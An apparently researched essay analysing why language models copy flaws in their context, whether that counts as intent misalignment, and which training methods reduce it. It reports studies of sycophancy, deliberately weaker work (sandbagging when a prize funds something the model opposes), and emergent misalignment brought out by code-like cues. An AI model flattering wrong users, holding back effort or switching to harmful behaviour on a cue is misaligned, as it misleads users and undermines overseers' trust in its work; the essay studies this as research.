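The idea of alignment behind the Codex experiment comes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he called an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. He meant this to describe the AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability, so an assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned if it thought the person liked apples. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he called this property "intent alignment".

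By this definition, quality matching is misalignment if the model is trying to do something other than help, such as continue the text in the most likely way. If the model is trying to help and gets it wrong, it has only made a mistake. It is difficult to find out what a language model is trying to do, if it is trying to do anything.

Chen and colleagues acknowledged this difficulty. They suggested that, because of how Codex was trained, it seems to be trying to extend the text more than to help the user. But Christiano had warned against inferring a system's motives from the objective that shaped it. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but people are not motivated to maximise it. Predicting text is an even poorer guide to the motives of the assistants of 2026, because developers first trained them on that objective and then rewarded them for good answers.

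### The four conditions in the Codex paper

Chen and colleagues replaced the question about motives with conditions that an experiment can check. Let A be one output, such as working code, and B another, such as buggy code. A model is intent misaligned if, in some case:

1. the user would prefer A,
2. the model outputs B,
3. the model is capable of outputting A, and
4. the model is capable of telling situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

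They traced the idea behind these conditions to Christiano and to a 2021 paper by Kenton and colleagues. The conditions are meant to be sufficient for misalignment, not necessary, so a model that doesn't meet them could still be misaligned.

"Capable" includes abilities that a model doesn't normally show. Chen and colleagues allow two ways of demonstrating such an ability. Researchers can get the model to do the task with a better prompt, by fine-tuning it on far less data than the original training used, or by changing its internals, as long as the method brings out an existing ability instead of adding a new one. They can also show that the model does another task that requires the ability, as long division requires subtraction.

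In the Codex experiment, the first condition is easy to accept because hardly any programmer wants a subtle bug. The researchers measured the second and inferred the third from Codex's lower bug rate when it was shown correct examples.

The researchers assumed the fourth without testing it. Some prompts contained a comment asking for correct code, and they supposed that they could easily fine-tune Codex to detect it. This is plausible, because a fixed sentence is easy to recognise, but it only covers the prompts that contained the comment. In the other prompts, Codex had only three buggy functions and a description from which to infer whether the next function should work.

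A direct test would mix ordinary requests with requests where a bug is wanted, such as a debugging exercise for students, and check whether the model can tell them apart.

The conditions also seem too broad. A proofreader who misses a typo she would have caught on another day meets all four, even though she was trying to do her job. Her client wanted clean text, she could have produced it, and she knew what the client wanted. By the same reasoning, a model that passes a task in 80 of 100 attempts would count as misaligned in the other 20. Chen and colleagues concede in a footnote that their definition has "various problems and subtleties", but they don't list them.

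One avoidable mistake is very weak evidence of what a model is trying to do. If the model makes more mistakes whenever its context is flawed, that is stronger evidence, but the pattern has at least four possible explanations.

### Misalignment: the ability is there but unused

The best evidence for misalignment comes from experiments that improved a model's work while leaving the flawed text in place. Removing the flawed text is less informative, because it also removes any other effects the text may have had on the model.

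Several experiments meet this standard. A general reminder about security helped GPT-5.6 Sol in insecure C and C++ projects, Karvonen's skill vector helped a chess model after random moves, and an instruction to put accuracy first made Gemini 3.8 Flash much less sycophantic. These models could do better than they did by default, even with the same flawed material in context.

Codex itself is a weaker example of an alignment failure. Instructing it to write correct code helped only a little, so most of the evidence for its ability comes from prompts without buggy code. Those prompts don't show that Codex could write good code after buggy examples, and it mostly didn't.

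Misalignment in this sense doesn't require hostility. In the AXRP interview, Christiano's stereotypical bad case was an AI working at cross purposes to humanity, perhaps because its goal is to make paperclips. A model that continues bad code with more bad code has no such aim. It harms the user as a side effect of doing a different task from the one the user intended. Chen and colleagues predicted that models would also continue insecure or biased code in kind, however good they were at writing secure, unbiased code.

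### Robustness failure: the flawed text disrupts the model

A model may do worse after buggy code because the prompt is unlike anything it saw in training. In that case it isn't really capable of writing good code after such a prompt, and the third condition fails. Chen and colleagues thought this was probably the most important alternative to rule out, but they considered it unlikely because bugs like the ones in their prompts should be common in Codex's training data.

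The bugs may well have been ordinary, but the prompts may still have been unusual. HumanEval's function descriptions include worked examples, and the buggy functions in the published sample prompt fail the examples in their own descriptions. For instance, the description of the planet function gives Venus as the answer for Earth and Mercury, but the code below it returns nothing. In public code, three functions in a row that fail their own examples are probably much rarer than three in a row with bugs.

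Chen and colleagues were more open to this diagnosis elsewhere in the paper. Codex could write prejudiced comments about groups of people when a prompt asked for comments unlike those in normal code. They suggested that this might be "more naturally understood as a robustness issue", because on such prompts Codex tends to behave like GPT-3, the general model it came from. In both cases the model relies on patterns in its training text, so the choice of label depends largely on how unusual the prompt seems.

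The kind of mistake a model makes is better evidence. A model that is imitating its context should repeat the context's flaw, while a model that is disrupted by it should make varied errors. By that standard, GPT-4 was imitating when it adopted a false expert's answers, while the results for misspelled translation instructions look more like disruption.

The Codex paper's definition of "capable" also makes the two diagnoses hard to separate. Suppose fine-tuning on a few hundred misspelled requests makes a model handle them as well as clean ones. That would normally count as repairing a robustness failure. But the paper counts a model as capable if a little fine-tuning is enough to make it do the task, so this model was already capable before the fine-tuning, and the third condition holds. Excluding robustness failures requires a narrower definition, such as being able to do the task after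 this particular prompt with no further training.

### A limit of ability: repair is a harder task

Flawed context sometimes changes the task itself. In the experiment by Dinh and colleagues, the models had to work around a bug in the function they were completing, which is harder than completing a correct one.

An agent that has to extend its own broken code is in a similar position, and so is a model that would have to re-add a hundred numbers to avoid relying on a wrong total. In such cases, a good result in a clean context doesn't establish the third condition, because it shows that the model can do an easier task.

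This explanation works badly for the original Codex result, because Codex could ignore the buggy functions in its prompt. A model could also ignore insecure web applications in neighbouring folders, so the explanation works badly there too.

The C and C++ projects fall in between. When the surrounding code was insecure, an agent had to think of the necessary check on its own instead of copying it. GPT-5.6 Sol improved after a reminder, which shows that part of its shortfall was ability it had but didn't use. Some of the remaining failures may come from a real limit on ability.

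Telling a capability failure from an alignment failure would require measuring how hard the flawed version of the task is. One way is to give skilled programmers the same flawed starting point. If they also do much worse with it, the model's drop in performance is weaker evidence of misalignment.

### Reasonable inference: the context shows what the user wants

Users often want a model to follow the context. Eight animals labelled "cat" may be a sign that the answer is always "cat", and "1+1=3" may define a new operation. A programmer expects new code to match the names and layout of the old code. If a model follows the context because it thinks the context shows what the user wants, it is trying to help, even when it guesses wrong. Christiano would compare it to the assistant who bought apples because it wrongly thought the user liked them.

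This argument is convincing for labels, formats and style, but much less so for security holes, which almost nobody wants. Even so, a missing check can be hard to interpret. A C function may leave out a length check because its caller has already done one, and a programmer new to the project might reasonably assume the omission was deliberate.

If the model has only misjudged what the user wants, telling it what they want should close the gap. Such instructions helped Codex, the agents in the C and C++ projects, and the programming tools that Huang and colleagues tested, but in most cases part of the gap remained.

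Wrong guesses about what users want can explain at most part of the problem. They may explain less than the improvements from security reminders suggest, because a reminder can also make a model more careful in general, whatever it had assumed about the user.

### The four conditions applied to five cases

The table applies the four conditions to the main kinds of flawed context.

| Flawed context | Does the user prefer A? | Does the model output B? | Is it capable of A? | Can it tell that A is wanted? |
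|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buggy examples (Codex) | Almost always | Yes, more often than after correct examples | Yes after correct examples; after buggy ones, the evidence is weak | Assumed |
| Insecure repositories | Almost always | Yes; the effect is large when the new code resembles existing code | Partly; a reminder helps with the insecure code still there | Likely, but not tested directly |
| Flipped labels | Depends on whether the labels are mistakes or a new rule | Yes, in some large models | Yes; the same models do well with correct labels | Often not, because the prompt fits both wishes |
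| Weak writing | Yes for accuracy; less clearly for style | Sometimes; most measured losses are small | Partly; rewriting a patient's account first recovers some accuracy | Likely for accuracy, but not tested directly |
| A user's wrong answer | Usually, though some users want agreement | Often in older models, rarely in GPT-5 on factual questions | Yes; the models often answer correctly without the suggestion | Likely; asking for accuracy changes the answers |

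The clearest case of misalignment is a model following a user's wrong answer. The question stays the same, the model often has the right answer, and a short instruction can restore it. The next clearest is writing insecure code in an insecure repository, although some of the gap between secure and insecure repositories is due to secure code helping the model. Following flipped labels is the least clear case, because even a perfectly helpful model couldn't always know what the user meant.

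The last column has the least evidence behind it. A model that responds to "put accuracy first" can recognise that request, but it may not have known that the user wanted accuracy before being told. The condition requires only the ability to tell the two situations apart, and it would be surprising if current models lacked it. Still, Chen and colleagues only assumed this ability in 2021, and later experiments on flawed context have mostly measured whether models can do the work, not whether they know what the user wants.

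### Does finding a bug on review show that the model could have avoided it?

When researchers asked coding agents to review their own insecure code, the agents found the exact bug about 70 per cent of the time, though they may have found some bugs only because they tend to list likely dangers. This might suggest that they could have written safe code in the first place. The Codex paper seems to allow that inference, because it counts a model as capable of a task if the model can do another task that requires it, which here would be reviewing.

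But that argument works only if the task requires the ability in question, and a model may be able to find a bug without being able to avoid writing it. Checking work is often easier than producing it. Most people, for example, can check a finished sudoku more easily than they can solve one. A request for a review also directs the model's attention to possible faults, whereas a model writing code has to anticipate them while working on everything else. A successful review does show that the agent has the relevant knowledge, for example that a path needs a length check.

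The argument is stronger if the agent then fixes the bug, because it has produced safe code in response to a general request that didn't name the problem. This demonstrates capability in the first way, through a better prompt. Suppose an agent leaves a security bug in 50 of 100 runs, finds 70 per cent of those bugs on review and fixes every one it finds. That leaves 15 insecure results, so the agent could have avoided 35 of the original 50 failures.

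The difference between writing and reviewing also matters less for an agent than it did for Codex. Codex wrote its code token by token and could not go back, but an agent can reread and revise its work repeatedly before reporting that it has finished, and the user judges only the final result. If an agent could have found the hole by checking once more and didn't, it is hard to argue that it did its best.

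Asking a model to review code would have been a poor test of its ability in 2021. Chen and colleagues found that Codex did badly at finding security vulnerabilities, even compared with rudimentary scanning tools. They didn't test whether it could spot the simpler bugs in its prompts. The agents of 2026 are much better reviewers, so lack of knowledge is a less plausible explanation for their insecure code.

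### Models that do better when told to try harder

Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* that encouragement makes quite a large difference to a model's writing. It would make no difference if the model always did its best.

They asked seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, to write essays, abstracts for grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and to translate from Chinese to English. Each prompt described a competition in which evaluators would pick the best piece and a win would fund a healthcare intervention at a children's hospital. One version ended there, and the other added an appeal about how important the competition was and how well the model needed to do.

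Three judge models then compared the two results without seeing the prompts. In a separate test, both prompts ended by giving the model a role, such as essayist or translator, described as "world-class" in one prompt and "skilled" in the other. The table shows how often the version with the stronger wording won, excluding ties. A rate of 50 per cent would mean the wording made no difference.

| Task | Appeal to try hard, against no appeal | "World-class", against "skilled" |
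|---|---|---|
| Essays | 84.0% | 74.4% |
| Grant abstracts | 80.6% | 60.8% |
| Incident reports | 80.7% | 55.1% |
| Translations | 61.8% | 54.4% |
| Average | 76.8% | 61.2% |

The appeal had a clear effect in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, and the role had a clear effect in 10. For incident reports and translations, the role's average effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

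Some of this may be a preference for length, since the judges tended to prefer longer texts and rarer words, and the appeal made incident reports about 66 words longer and essays about 17. Translations are a better test, because the source text largely fixes their length. The judges preferred the translations written with the appeal in only 61.8 per cent of comparisons, but another model that rated the translations blind also scored those as more fluent and idiomatic. So the improvement seems real, but it is probably smaller than the average suggests.

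A win rate also doesn't show how much better the winning text was. A tiny but consistent improvement could win most comparisons.

The role test is harder to interpret because, without a neutral baseline, it doesn't show whether "world-class" raised the quality or "skilled" lowered it. A model told that it is a skilled essayist is arguably following instructions when it writes prose that is only skilled. The result also fits the idea that models adjust their work to the kind of author the text suggests, though here the prompt states the author's level instead of implying it through earlier mistakes.

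The appeal test includes a default condition, which produced worse results than the appeal. This supports one premise of the misalignment diagnosis, that a model's ordinary output can fall short of its ability even when nothing in the context is flawed. Chen and colleagues had reported the same of Codex with no examples in its prompt.

The appeal test seems to satisfy all four conditions for misalignment. The prompt made the wish for quality explicit by saying that evaluators would choose the best piece. The model still wrote a weaker piece than it did after a few more sentences that gave no help with the task. This could mean that intent misalignment is common in everyday writing, or that the conditions are too broad, since most people would hardly call a model misaligned for writing a decent essay that it could have polished further.

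Zhou and Ackerman mainly tested whether models work harder for outcomes they claim to prefer. They had each model choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people from different countries, and then promised it either a high-ranked or a low-ranked outcome as the prize. The direct appeal worked, but work done for the high-ranked prize won 51.2 per cent of comparisons, which is no better than chance. The prize result is evidence against one possible explanation for unused ability, that the models hold back because they don't care enough about the result.

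Harmful prizes lowered the quality of the models' work. When a win would fund something that post-training had probably taught the models to oppose, their work won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with work from a prompt that offered no prize. The effect was strongest for grant abstracts, which won only 29.9 per cent. Zhou and Ackerman say this looks like sandbagging, because the drop in quality depended on what winning would lead to.

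In the appeal and role tests, the models answered without reasoning first, and Zhou and Ackerman didn't include the most advanced models of the time. Models that plan and revise before answering may already do some of what the appeal brought out. The tests also covered only writing, which other models judged, so they don't show that an appeal would make code or arithmetic more correct.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

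The first condition depends on what users want, and developers have to make a default assumption about that. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company intends its models to behave. In the October 2025 version's chapter "Do the best work", OpenAI asks models to avoid mistakes that make a response less accurate or useful, and recommends checking an answer or comparing several methods where errors are likely. It also says that code meant to be used should typically run without syntax errors.

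OpenAI also says that the factual content of an answer to an objective question should not depend on how the user phrases the question, and that a model should not change its position just to agree with the user. This rules out adopting a user's wrong answer and, read literally, giving a less accurate answer to someone who asks in clumsy English. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated the document in August 2026 to clarify, among other things, how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

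The rules for existing flaws are less obvious. One example in the Spec is a function that should find the smallest number in a list. It starts its search from zero, so it returns zero for any list of positive numbers. If a developer's program asks the model to add type labels and output only the code, OpenAI treats fixing the bug as a violation. If a user asks for type labels in a chat, the model should still leave the bug in the code but point it out.

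The example is about editing code that the user already has, so it doesn't permit a coding agent to match the quality of the context when it writes a new function. Leaving a flaw in a neighbouring file respects the limits of the task, but copying that flaw into the new function adds an error, so the rule on accuracy applies.

OpenAI's ranking of instructions supports this reading. Models may set aside the lowest-ranking rules, called guidelines, because of hints in the context. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. But the rules on accuracy and sycophancy rank one level higher, and only an explicit instruction can override them. So a model may write a buggy function if a teacher asks for one, but not just because the file it's working in is full of bugs.

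By default, text that an agent reads through its tools and the model's own earlier replies have no authority as instructions. OpenAI made an exception in October 2025 under which models may, in some cases, treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority if this fits what the user wants. A project's written style guide would be a natural example, but code that lacks a security check would not, because copying that omission goes against what the user wants.

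OpenAI's list of risks separates "misaligned goals", where a model pursues the wrong objective, from "execution errors", where it understands the task but carries it out badly. A copied security hole could fit either category. The agent may have thought its task was to stay consistent with the old code, or it may have understood that the code should be safe and failed to make it so. OpenAI also counts misunderstanding the task as a misaligned goal, whereas Christiano would call a model that misunderstands aligned as long as it is trying to help.

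These are targets, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't fully meet them. In its tests against the Spec, later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance, with higher-quality work among the improvements. An overall score can't show whether models break the accuracy rule more often when the context is flawed. Finding that out would require running the same tests with clean and flawed versions of each prompt.

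## Which training choices reduce quality matching?

Developers can change the text a base model learns from or change its post-training. Either change can improve the model's work on average without making it less dependent on context. For example, if the pass rate rises from 80 to 90 per cent after good code and from 50 to 60 per cent after flawed code, users are better off, but the quality gap is still 30 points. The gap can also shrink for a bad reason, if the model stops learning from good context. Telling these outcomes apart requires scores with good, neutral and flawed context, but few training studies report all three.

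### Filtering and cleaning the training data

Removing flaws from training text may keep models from learning them. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Clean Code, Better Models*, tried this with code smells, which are signs of poor design such as unclear names, unused code or functions with too many inputs. Code with smells can still run correctly. The code-analysis tool SonarQube found more than 200,000 smells in a public collection of about 450,000 Python functions that developers often use to train models. The researchers built a tool that uses a language model to rewrite the functions, and it removed 91.6 per cent of the smells.

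Fine-tuning on the cleaned functions reduced code smells in newly written code by 79.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V2 and 83.1 per cent for Qwen-Coder, both now old models. But rewriting code to clean it can also introduce bugs. When the researchers tested the rewritten code in 50 projects, it was only 91.3 per cent correct.

These results show better average quality, but they don't show that the models became less sensitive to bad code in a prompt. The earlier example of careful and careless authors suggests that this sensitivity depends on how developers improve the data. For example, they could filter out enough files to cut the share of careless authors from 20 to 5 per cent, or they could keep every file and fix 80 per cent of the bugs.

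| Predicted chance of a bug in the next function | No code in context | After three clean functions | After three buggy functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 18.0% | 11.6% | 48.8% |
| Filtered data | 12.0% | 10.4% | 44.7% |
| Cleaned data | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.8% |

Filtering lowers the bug rate without context by a third, but the gap between the bug rates after buggy code and after clean code only shrinks from about 37 points to 34. Careless authors are rarer in the filtered data, but three buggy functions are still strong evidence that a careless author wrote the file. Cleaning reduces the gap to 6.5 points because even the careless authors' functions now mostly work, though the model is still about three times as likely to write a bug after buggy code as after clean code.

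The example assumes the cleaning tool fixes every kind of bug equally often. A real tool would probably miss subtle bugs, like those in the Codex experiment, more often than obvious ones.

Filtering also has drawbacks. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues argue that removing all undesirable text severely limits what a model can do, and that less varied training data can make it less robust. For example, buggy code might more easily disrupt a model that has rarely seen it.

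### Labelling text by quality

Chen and colleagues suggested labelling the training text by quality, so that a model can learn from bad code without writing it by default. Korbak and colleagues tested this idea, called conditional training, on small models with 124 million parameters. It has three steps:

1. A program scores every sentence or line of the training text.
2. A marker meaning "good" goes before each segment that scores above a threshold, and a marker meaning "bad" goes before the rest. The model then learns to predict the marked text as usual.
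3. When someone uses the model, the software supplies the "good" marker and the model continues from there.

In the earlier notation, the model now predicts P(next | context, good) instead of P(next | context). Keskar and colleagues used similar markers in 2019, but Korbak and colleagues found that marking each segment worked much better than marking whole documents.

Researchers trained separate models to avoid offensive text, to avoid personal information and to follow PEP 8, the style guide for Python. The average score for offensive text fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with markers that labelled training text as good or bad. Filtering the training data produced better-styled Python than markers did, but markers offered a good trade-off between quality and general ability on all three tasks. Using feedback from the start of training worked at least as well as training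 a model normally and correcting it afterwards, and sometimes much better.

The researchers cited the Codex problem as a reason for the Python test, but their main scores come from text the models wrote when prompted only with the marker, so those scores measure average quality. To measure the gap, one would put badly styled code in the context and check whether the "good" marker still leads to well-styled code.

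In theory, markers can narrow the gap, but they also create a new dependence. Take the original data from the example above, and suppose a checker marks 80 per cent of the buggy functions as bad and everything else as good. After three buggy functions, a request for good code lowers the predicted bug rate from 49 to 16 per cent. After three clean functions, it lowers the rate from 12 to about 3 per cent. The gap shrinks from 37 points to about 13 but doesn't close, because careless authors write more of the bugs that the checker misses.

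With the "bad" marker, the predicted bug rate is 100 per cent, because the checker only gives that marker to buggy functions. Without markers, the rate never exceeded 50 per cent, however bad the context was. The markers improve the output when the software adds the "good" one, but they also teach the model to write bad code reliably in response to a short cue. This could do harm if the software leaves out the "good" marker, or if something in the user's files resembles the "bad" one.

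### Bad behaviour that only appears with a cue

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues showed in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that a cue can bring out behaviour that training seemed to have removed. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in other ways, such as giving dangerous medical advice.

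One proposed remedy is to mix good examples in with the bad ones. Researchers fine-tuned two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on mixtures of insecure code and helpful chat, then asked them open questions unrelated to code. In one condition, they also told the model to write its answer inside a piece of Python text, similar in format to the insecure code.

| Share of misaligned answers | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
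|---|---|---|
| Plain questions, up to 90% insecure code in training | below 0.4% | below 2.1% |
| Python format, 20% insecure code | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| Python format, 90% insecure code | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Misalignment appeared with the Python format even when only 5 per cent of the training examples were insecure code. The result was similar when the good examples came in a second round of training. After 10,000 of them, a model could pass the standard test but still misbehave when the prompt had code-related cues.

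Another remedy, inoculation prompting, is more like quality labels. Developers add a statement to the bad training examples that makes the behaviour acceptable, such as that the user wants insecure code for teaching. This prevented misalignment on questions with no added statement, but similar statements could then trigger it, even when they had the opposite meaning. This triggering effect was weaker but still present when the model had generated the training examples itself or when the examples included reasoning.

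This suggests that the influence of bad training examples can remain tied to contexts that resemble them. It isn't an example of quality matching, because an instruction about format is not a flaw and dangerous advice is not just weak work. But if the same is true of ordinary bugs, adding clean data could improve a model's scores on clean prompts and leave it almost as likely to write bugs in buggy files. Even so, the remedies also made misaligned answers less common when the cue was present.

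### Training on preferences

In preference training, people or other models compare a model's answers, and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. This can raise average quality while widening the gap between the model's answer and the best it could give when a prompt contains a user's mistake. As Shapira, Cheng and Orgad note in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), both people and the models trained to predict their preferences rate agreeable answers higher, so training rewards agreement even when the user is wrong.

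The problem is worst when the user also judges the answers, because someone who holds a false belief is unlikely to notice that an answer that agrees with it is wrong. The same person may judge answers well when the prompt contains no mistake, so overall ratings can improve while this problem gets worse.

One remedy is to fine-tune models on artificial prompts in which the user's opinion is unrelated to whether a claim is true, as Jerry Wei and colleagues did. Developers need to know which claims are true to do this. A model can also learn from such data that opinions never matter, even though a user who disagrees is sometimes right.

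### Training a model to be consistent

Consistency training adds an irrelevant or misleading cue, such as "I like answer A", to a prompt and trains the model to give the answer it gave without the cue, so the method doesn't need correct answers. Irpan, Turner and colleagues compared two versions of it in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025).

The first trains the model's outputs. The original model answers the clean prompt, and training then minimises

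loss = −log P<sub>θ</sub>(y | prompt with cue),

where y is the answer to the clean prompt and θ stands for the parameters being adjusted. This penalises the model whenever the cue makes its earlier answer less likely.

The second version trains the model's activations, using

loss = average over tokens and layers of ‖h<sub>θ</sub>(prompt with cue) − h<sub>original</sub>(clean prompt)‖².

h is a layer's activations at one token. The average covers only the tokens that both prompts share after the cue, so training makes the model process the rest of the prompt as if the cue were not there.

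The researchers tested both versions on multiple-choice questions where the user suggested a wrong answer. They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the answer to the clean prompt more likely and the answer to the prompt with the cue less likely.

| Questions where the model did not choose the user's wrong answer | Before training | Consistent outputs | Consistent activations | DPO |
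|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 72.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 73.0% |

Consistency training improved the Gemma models by about 10 to 15 points. Training on outputs hardly changed their accuracy on plain questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already resisted most suggestions, gained much less.

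Even a model that completely ignored the user's suggestion would not avoid the suggested answer 100 per cent of the time, because it would sometimes choose that answer by mistake. When Irpan and colleagues replaced Gemma 2 2B's activations on the prompt with those from the clean version, the model avoided the suggested answer 86 per cent of the time. If that is roughly the best result to expect, consistency training closed only 35 to 41 per cent of the gap to it.

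Training a model on its own answers also protects its average quality. When the researchers trained Gemini on answers from the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo instead, its accuracy on plain questions fell from 90.3 to 66.4 per cent. But a model that gets a plain question wrong learns to get it wrong consistently, so the method can't raise quality much above its level on plain questions.

### Consistency also weakens good advice

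Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) found in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* that consistency training reduces both the harm from wrong suggestions and the help from right ones. Ideally, it would remove the harm and keep the help. They applied four methods, including the two above, to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, then tested the models with suggestions of both right and wrong answers.

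Before training, both models followed more than half of the suggestions on questions they couldn't answer alone. Afterwards, they followed far fewer, whether right or wrong. The drop in influence for correct suggestions ranged from 2 points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones. The training encourages this, because a model can minimise each of these losses by ignoring the suggestion, and 80 per cent of the suggestions in training were wrong.

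The researchers then tried to adapt one of the methods to distinguish correct suggestions from incorrect ones, by training the model to give the right answer when the suggestion was correct. This mostly weakened the whole effect instead of preserving the influence of correct suggestions.

The methods were also less general than their main results suggest:

- The training put every suggestion before the question. When the suggestion came at the very end of the prompt, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of the harmful influence.
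- Resistance to suggestions transferred only partly to other cues, such as wrong worked examples or a planted earlier answer. In Llama, training on outputs barely changed how often the model followed these.
- On Gemma, training on the model's own answers to clean prompts, with no suggestions at all, achieved two-thirds of the reduction that training on outputs did. So much of the benefit there didn't come from learning consistency.

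The models seem to keep the mechanism through which a cue affects the answer. Gupta and colleagues reset a few attention heads to the values they have without a cue, and this corrected 60 to 91 per cent of the remaining errors caused by cues. Resetting random heads corrected at most 12 per cent. These were small models that answered with a single letter, so models that reason before answering may learn something different.

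### Training with planted errors

Nam and colleagues, who measured how planted errors affect models, also trained models with such errors. They compared two versions of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check as correct. One version used clean prompts, while the other included some prompts with wrong answers that appeared to come from the user or from the model's earlier turns. The model still earned its reward only for the right answer. They also compared direct preference optimization (DPO) with and without planted errors of this kind.

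Three small models were trained on ARC, a set of school science questions, and tested on ARC and two harder sets, MMLU-Pro and GPQA. For social reasoning, the training set was ToMBench, which has questions about what people believe and intend, and the test sets were ToMBench, SocialIQA and MotiveBench. The table gives some of the results when the user suggested a wrong answer. The first column of scores is the neutral baseline, from the model before this training and with no wrong answer suggested.

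| Accuracy (%) | Untrained, no error | Untrained, user's error | Ordinary RLVR, user's error | RLVR with planted errors, user's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, ARC | 91.37 | 71.56 | 14.35 | 91.54 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, GPQA | 28.79 | 7.07 | 8.08 | 27.78 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ARC | 85.71 | 57.01 | 67.53 | 87.26 |
| Qwen3 4B, ARC | 96.98 | 92.28 | 92.98 | 94.50 |
| Qwen3 4B, MMLU-Pro | 65.68 | 57.35 | 60.28 | 56.50 |
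| Qwen3 4B, GPQA | 40.91 | 36.36 | 34.85 | 34.34 |
| Qwen3 4B, MotiveBench | 67.36 | 22.05 | 25.36 | 62.08 |

Qwen2.5 3B changed the most. After ordinary RLVR, it was far worse at resisting the user's mistakes on ARC, and its accuracy fell to 14.35 per cent. Training with planted errors brought it back to its neutral baseline. Rewarding correct answers is therefore not enough if every training prompt is clean. But the size of the drop may be an accident of one training run, because the other two models didn't show it. Neither did Qwen2.5 when the errors came from three earlier replies, where its accuracy fell only from 86.56 to 83.65 per cent.

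Averaged over models and tasks, RLVR with planted errors scored 60 per cent higher than ordinary RLVR when the user made the mistakes, and 43 per cent higher when they appeared as the model's own. For DPO, the improvements were 35 and 34 per cent. These are relative increases, not percentage points. The 60 per cent figure is partly due to Qwen2.5's collapse, which lowered the average for ordinary RLVR.

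Qwen3 4B, the strongest of the three, gained little or nothing on the science and knowledge questions. On ARC it had little to gain, because the user's error had lowered its accuracy by less than 5 points. On GPQA it had much more to gain, since three planted replies had lowered its accuracy from 40.91 to 17.17 per cent, but after training with planted errors it still scored only 17.68. The training may have changed Qwen3 little because it made few mistakes on the easy training questions, even with errors in the context. It did improve on social reasoning, where the errors had lowered its accuracy more.

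### Did the models learn to ignore errors or to use them as hints?

Every planted answer in this experiment was wrong, so a model could learn to rule out whatever answer the context names instead of ignoring it.

Gemma 2 2B may have learned to rule out the planted answer and guess among the other options. After training with planted errors, it got 33.83 per cent of GPQA questions right when given three planted replies, but only 14.14 per cent on its first attempt with no planted errors. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing among the remaining three would give a score of about 33 per cent. If the model had ignored the planted answers, its score would have stayed near 14 per cent.

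Nam and colleagues didn't test whether the trained models would still accept a correct suggestion. A model that had learned to rule out the user's answer would do worse when the user was right, but this experiment would not detect that.

The training also did little to help models recover from their own real mistakes. Without training, Qwen3 4B's accuracy on GPQA rose from 43.43 per cent with one attempt to 54.04 with three. Its accuracy after three attempts was 53.03 per cent with ordinary RLVR and 54.04 with planted errors, the same as without training. On SocialIQA, planted errors in training raised its score after three attempts by only about one point. Gemma improved more on GPQA, from 15.15 to 34.85 per cent after three attempts, but learning to avoid answers it had already given could also explain this.

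Nam and colleagues explain that ignoring a bad answer is a different skill from finding a good one. Their training aims to restore the ability the model had without the error. But a model's real mistakes occur mostly on problems it finds hard, so restoring that ability may not be enough to solve them.

### Making the cue right half the time

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, trained a model on two-option questions with added claims such as "90% of people choose X". The claim was right in half of the training prompts and wrong in the other half, so the model was not rewarded for consistently following it or consistently opposing it.

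The reward had three parts: one for a readable answer with reasoning, one for correctness, and one that depended on whether the claim was right. When the claim was wrong, the model gained a bonus for the right answer and lost the same amount for following the claim. When the claim was right, the model lost points for a wrong answer but got no extra reward for agreeing.

The table shows Qwen3 4B's accuracy on subjects that were not in the training data. The training included only claims about what most people choose, so the appeals to authority, such as "Research shows X is correct", test whether the effect transfers.

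| Accuracy of Qwen3 4B | No claim | Majority, right | Majority, wrong | Authority, right | Authority, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.0% | 83.8% | 70.1% | 82.5% | 73.1% |
| After training | 84.4% | 91.9% | 83.3% | 87.9% | 75.6% |

For claims about the majority, training raised average quality and narrowed the gap between right and wrong claims from 13.7 to 8.6 points. Before training, a wrong claim lowered quality by 6.9 points compared with no claim, and afterwards it lowered quality by only 1.1. The benefit of a right claim stayed about the same, at 6.8 points before and 7.5 after. This is close to the ideal result, but a little odd, because a model that had learned to ignore the claims should also have lost the benefit of the right ones.

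For appeals to authority, accuracy also rose in every condition, but the gap widened from 9.4 to 12.3 points. Accuracy improved much more with no claim than with a wrong authority. Average quality can therefore improve while the quality gap widens, even within one experiment. The test had only 432 questions, so differences of a few points are uncertain.

Wang and colleagues also trained a version using only wrong claims, much as in the planted-error experiment. They measured how often the model kept the answer it had given without a claim. When the majority was wrong, this rose from 63.6 to 84.2 per cent. When the majority was right, it fell from 90.4 to 71.2 per cent, so the model had become more likely to change its answer in response to a correct majority. Training with balanced claims gave 80.0 per cent when the majority was wrong and 89.7 per cent when it was right. This is good evidence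 that training should include correct cues as well as wrong ones.

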